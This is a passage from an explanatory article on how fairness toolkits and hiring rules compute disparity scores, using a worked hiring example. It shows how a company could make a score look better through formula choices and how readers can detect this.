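Oracle's AutoMLx documentation, *Fairness*, describes a plain mean of the complement gaps. Users can instead ask for the maximum, 0.353, or the full list. They can also replace differences with ratios. Oracle inverts any ratio below 1, whereas Fairlearn's ratios are never above 1. FairBench's "maxrel" reduction is one minus the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest. For the hiring example, Fairlearn's ratio is 0.20 and FairBench's maxrel is 0.80. A reader who mistook the 0.80 for a ratio would think the hiring tool just met the four-fifths rule.

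A score that covers both true and false positive rates must also combine two gaps into one number. Fairlearn's "equalized odds difference" is the larger of the two gaps. AIF360 offers both this score and an "average odds difference", which averages the signed differences. Suppose the unprivileged group's true positive rate is 0.20 lower than the privileged group's, and its false positive rate is 0.20 higher. The classifier makes both kinds of error more often for the unprivileged group, yet the average odds difference is zero.

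AIF360's generalised entropy also differs from the version in the hiring example, which counted selection as the benefit and came to 0.027. AIF360 assigns each person a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative. A group's average benefit is therefore one plus its selection rate minus the share of its members who deserve selection. If the share deserving selection matched the selection rate in every group (50% of A, 40% of B, 30% of C and 10% of D), every group's average would be 1 and the score between groups would be zero, even if the tool selected the wrong people within each group.

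FairBench prints disparities and performance levels in the same table. For selection rates in the hiring example, its pairwise report would include the following.

| FairBench label | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| maxdiff | 0.40 | Largest pairwise gap |
| maxrel | 0.80 | One minus the lowest rate over the highest |
| gini | 0.25 | Inequality between the four rates, ignoring group size |
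| mean | 0.325 | Average selection rate, ignoring group size |
| wmean | 0.435 | Average selection rate, weighted by group size |

The last two are not disparities, although Krasanakis and Papadopoulos used "weighted mean" for an average of comparisons. An example in FairBench's documentation uses `pairwise_wmean_acc` as a tool's accuracy, although the name suggests a comparison of pairs. A company that halved every group's selection rate would halve its wmean without making the groups more equal in relative terms.

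To interpret the label "largestmaxdiff", a reader also needs to know the report type. FairBench's *Report keys* defines it as the largest gap from the biggest group, or from the whole population if the report includes that as a group. In the hiring example it could therefore be 0.40 or 0.335. FairBench's "vsall" reports include the whole population, and its pairwise reports do not.

### When a score depends on one person

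FairBench's tutorial *Full reports* splits 3,537 people by sex and race into ten subgroups. The largest has 1,458 African-American men, while another has five Native American men and another just one Native American woman. The tutorial warns that results for a subgroup of one are statistical noise. It advises leaving out subgroups of fewer than ten people, but keeps them in the example for brevity.

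A subgroup of one person has a selection rate of either 0 or 1. If the other nine subgroups have rates from 0.241 to 0.667, the range in the tutorial's table of results, the largest gap without the woman is 0.43. Adding her raises it to 0.67 if the tool's prediction for her is negative and to 0.76 if it is positive. A prevalence-weighted mean gap would change by less than 0.001 either way.

The tutorial's table can't describe the ten subgroups listed above it. One of those subgroups has a single member, so its rate must be 0 or 1, but the table's lowest rate isn't 0 and its highest isn't 1. A later printout has twelve subgroups, including Asian women and Asian men, so the tutorial apparently combines output from different runs. This mismatch does little harm in a tutorial, but in an audit it would be a good reason to ask for the underlying counts.

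The recommended minimum of ten would remove only six people, but those six are the only Native Americans in the data. An auditor can reasonably leave them out when taking a maximum over subgroups. The report should still list them, with the number of positive predictions in each subgroup, so that readers know whom the score omits.

A larger group can have the same problem if few of its members count toward the rate. The examples in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* use 18 people in groups of four, six and eight. The equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value, and it depends on only three people. One group had two people who did not deserve selection, and the tool selected both. Another group had only one such person, and the tool rejected that person. The report therefore needs to give the number of people used to calculate each rate, which can be much smaller than the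 group.

### Comparisons that rules prescribe

In the hiring example, B just passes the four-fifths rule, and C and D fail. The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, qualify it in two ways. A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if it comes from small numbers.

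Fairlearn objects to using 0.8 as a general test of fairness because it considers the threshold invalid outside US employment law, such as for a lending or medical tool. In employment law, failing the rule can help establish a *prima facie* case, meaning enough initial evidence to require an answer from the employer. Failing does not prove illegal discrimination, and passing does not rule it out.

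The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the guidelines that are the official source of the four-fifths rule. This would not repeal the Civil Rights Act, under which applicants sue, and the four-fifths ratio is one of several statistics that plaintiffs can use.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no passing score. The city's rule specifies the categories and requires employers to publish the number of applicants and the rate for each category. Employers therefore have much less room to choose a favorable formula than they would if they published only a single score.

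If a tool gives applicants scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the base measure is the share of each category that scores above the median. This can miss the disparity that matters to applicants. If an employer interviews only the top 10%, members of two groups may be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of getting an interview.

An auditor may omit the impact ratio of a category with less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then include a justification, the category's number of applicants and its selection rate. In the city's worked example, the category with the lowest ratio has 17 women, less than 1% of the applicants, so an auditor could omit its ratio. In the hiring example, D has 5% of the applicants, so an auditor would have to report its ratio.

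The exclusion also helps when a tiny group has the highest rate. In the earlier example, a fifth group with ten applicants (about 1%) and a rate of 0.70 would lower A's impact ratio to 0.71. The auditor could leave that group out, which would restore A's ratio to 1.00.

#### The draft European standard

The EU's AI Act sets the requirements, and technical standards explain how to meet them. The planned standard on bias is prEN 18283. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalog, it covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias from data and from algorithm design.

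The draft opened for public comment in October 2026 and was still under development in early December, according to Napolitano (2026) in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The Act will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

Under the draft's procedure, as Napolitano describes it, a provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the categories in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider then chooses and justifies a metric for each risk, and sets the tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

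The hiring tool meets a tolerance of 0.10 on some scores and not on others, so a provider that sets only the tolerance in advance could still pass by changing the formula. The provider therefore needs to fix the comparison, weights and reduction at the same time as the tolerance.

The draft also requires providers to show that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming it is until someone proves otherwise. This is the "pessimist" position in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. If that means providers must rule out every gap above the tolerance, even B's result would be insufficient at a tolerance of 0.10, because the 95% interval for its complement gap includes a shortfall of 0.117.

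Outsiders will have little chance to check any of this. Napolitano objects that only providers and authorities see the bias profile, and that the developers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. To prepare for the standard, FairBench has added "conflate" reports, which keep every pairwise comparison instead of reducing them. These reports would give authorities more detail than a single score, but would help applicants only if the provider published them.

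### How to lower a score without changing a decision

Suppose the company has to publish a score for the hiring tool and wants it to be below 0.10. The table shows how the company could get such a score from the same 1,000 decisions.

| Cumulative change | Possible justification | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap among four groups | Starting point | 0.40 |
| Leave out D | Too few people for a reliable rate | 0.20 |
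| Compare each group with everyone remaining | Fairlearn offers this option | 0.153 |
| Merge B and C | Larger groups give steadier estimates | 0.081 |
| Multiply each gap by prevalence | Kearns and colleagues use this weight | 0.030 |

The final report might describe an audit of 950 applicants in two groups, with a disparity score of 0.030 and a tolerance of 0.10. That score is less than a tenth of the original, and the group with the lowest selection rate no longer appears, even though every sentence in the report could be accurate and each change has a precedent.

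An outsider can recover much of what a report leaves out. Suppose the report gives the two group sizes, 600 and 350, and the selection rate for all 950 people, 0.453, which implies 430 selections. If the company has said elsewhere that it received 1,000 applications and selected 435 people, then the report must have left out 50 applicants, of whom the tool selected five, so D's selection rate is 0.10.

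Next, the outsider can remove the size weights. The larger group has 63.2% of the 950 applicants, so its weighted gap of 0.030 is an unweighted gap of 0.047. The smaller group has 36.8%, so its unweighted gap is 0.081. One group's rate must be above the overall rate and the other's below it, so the two rates differ by about 0.129. The report doesn't show which group has the higher rate, so the ratio of the lower rate to the higher could be about 0.74 or 0.76. Both fail the four-fifths rule.

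The outsider can't work out separate rates for B and C. Their combined rate of 0.371 fits the actual rates of 0.40 and 0.30, but it would also fit if both groups had the same rate. Only a table with the original categories would show the difference.

Splitting a group can lower a score too. If the company divided A into two groups of 300 with the same selection rate, the largest weighted gap among the listed groups would fall from 0.039 to 0.0195. The tool would then satisfy γ = 0.02, unless the auditor also kept A in the family of subgroups.

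Switching the outcome from selection to rejection also changes the ratio. The lowest selection rate is 0.20 times the highest, but the lowest rejection rate is 0.56 times the highest. A company could call either number its "disparity ratio".

A company with several vacancies can also change the score by pooling them or reporting them separately. Fairlearn gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, who tended to apply to more competitive departments. With separate scores, differences in where people apply don't count against the tool, but each group can have very few applicants per vacancy. The company should choose the level of detail before it sees the scores, and report the pooled score as well.

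The easiest way to make a tool look fair may be to calculate many scores and publish the best one. FairBench offers more than 300 standardized measures, according to its code repository. Calculating all of them is a reasonable way to look for problems, as long as the company doesn't then choose the one that makes its tool look fairest. A reader can ask when the company chose its score, and what last year's formula gives on this year's data.

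### What a report should state

A reader should be able to recalculate the score from the report. The table shows the minimum for the hiring tool.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups and sizes | A 600, B 250, C 100, D 50; nobody left out and no categories merged |
| Base measure | Selection rate, 0.435 overall |
| Comparison | Absolute difference between every two groups |
| Weights | None |
| Reduction | Maximum |
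| Score | 0.40, between A and D |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the A–D gap: 0.28 to 0.47 |

The full table of group values belongs next to these entries.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 | 0.50 |
| B | 250 | 100 | 0.40 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| D | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |

For true or false positive rates, the report also needs the number of people in each rate's denominator, because weighting groups by their share of all applicants is wrong for those measures. If groups overlap, the report should note the overlap and give the number of times the score can count one person.

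The interval for A and D uses a method suited to small counts. It assumes the auditor chose the pair in advance, so it doesn't account for picking the largest of six gaps. A report should state whether its interval corrects for this selection and for the upward bias from sampling noise.

Software won't necessarily supply a suitable interval. Fairlearn calculates bootstrap intervals only if the user asks for them and chooses the percentiles. An example in its documentation uses the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles, which give a 68% interval. A user who copied those settings would get a much narrower interval than the usual 95% one.

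A reader can use the group table to run some quick checks. If each person belongs to exactly one group, the group sizes and the selections should each add up to their totals. Each rate must be possible for a group of that size. For example, a group of 50 can't have a selection rate of 0.33, because 16 selections give 0.32 and 17 give 0.34.
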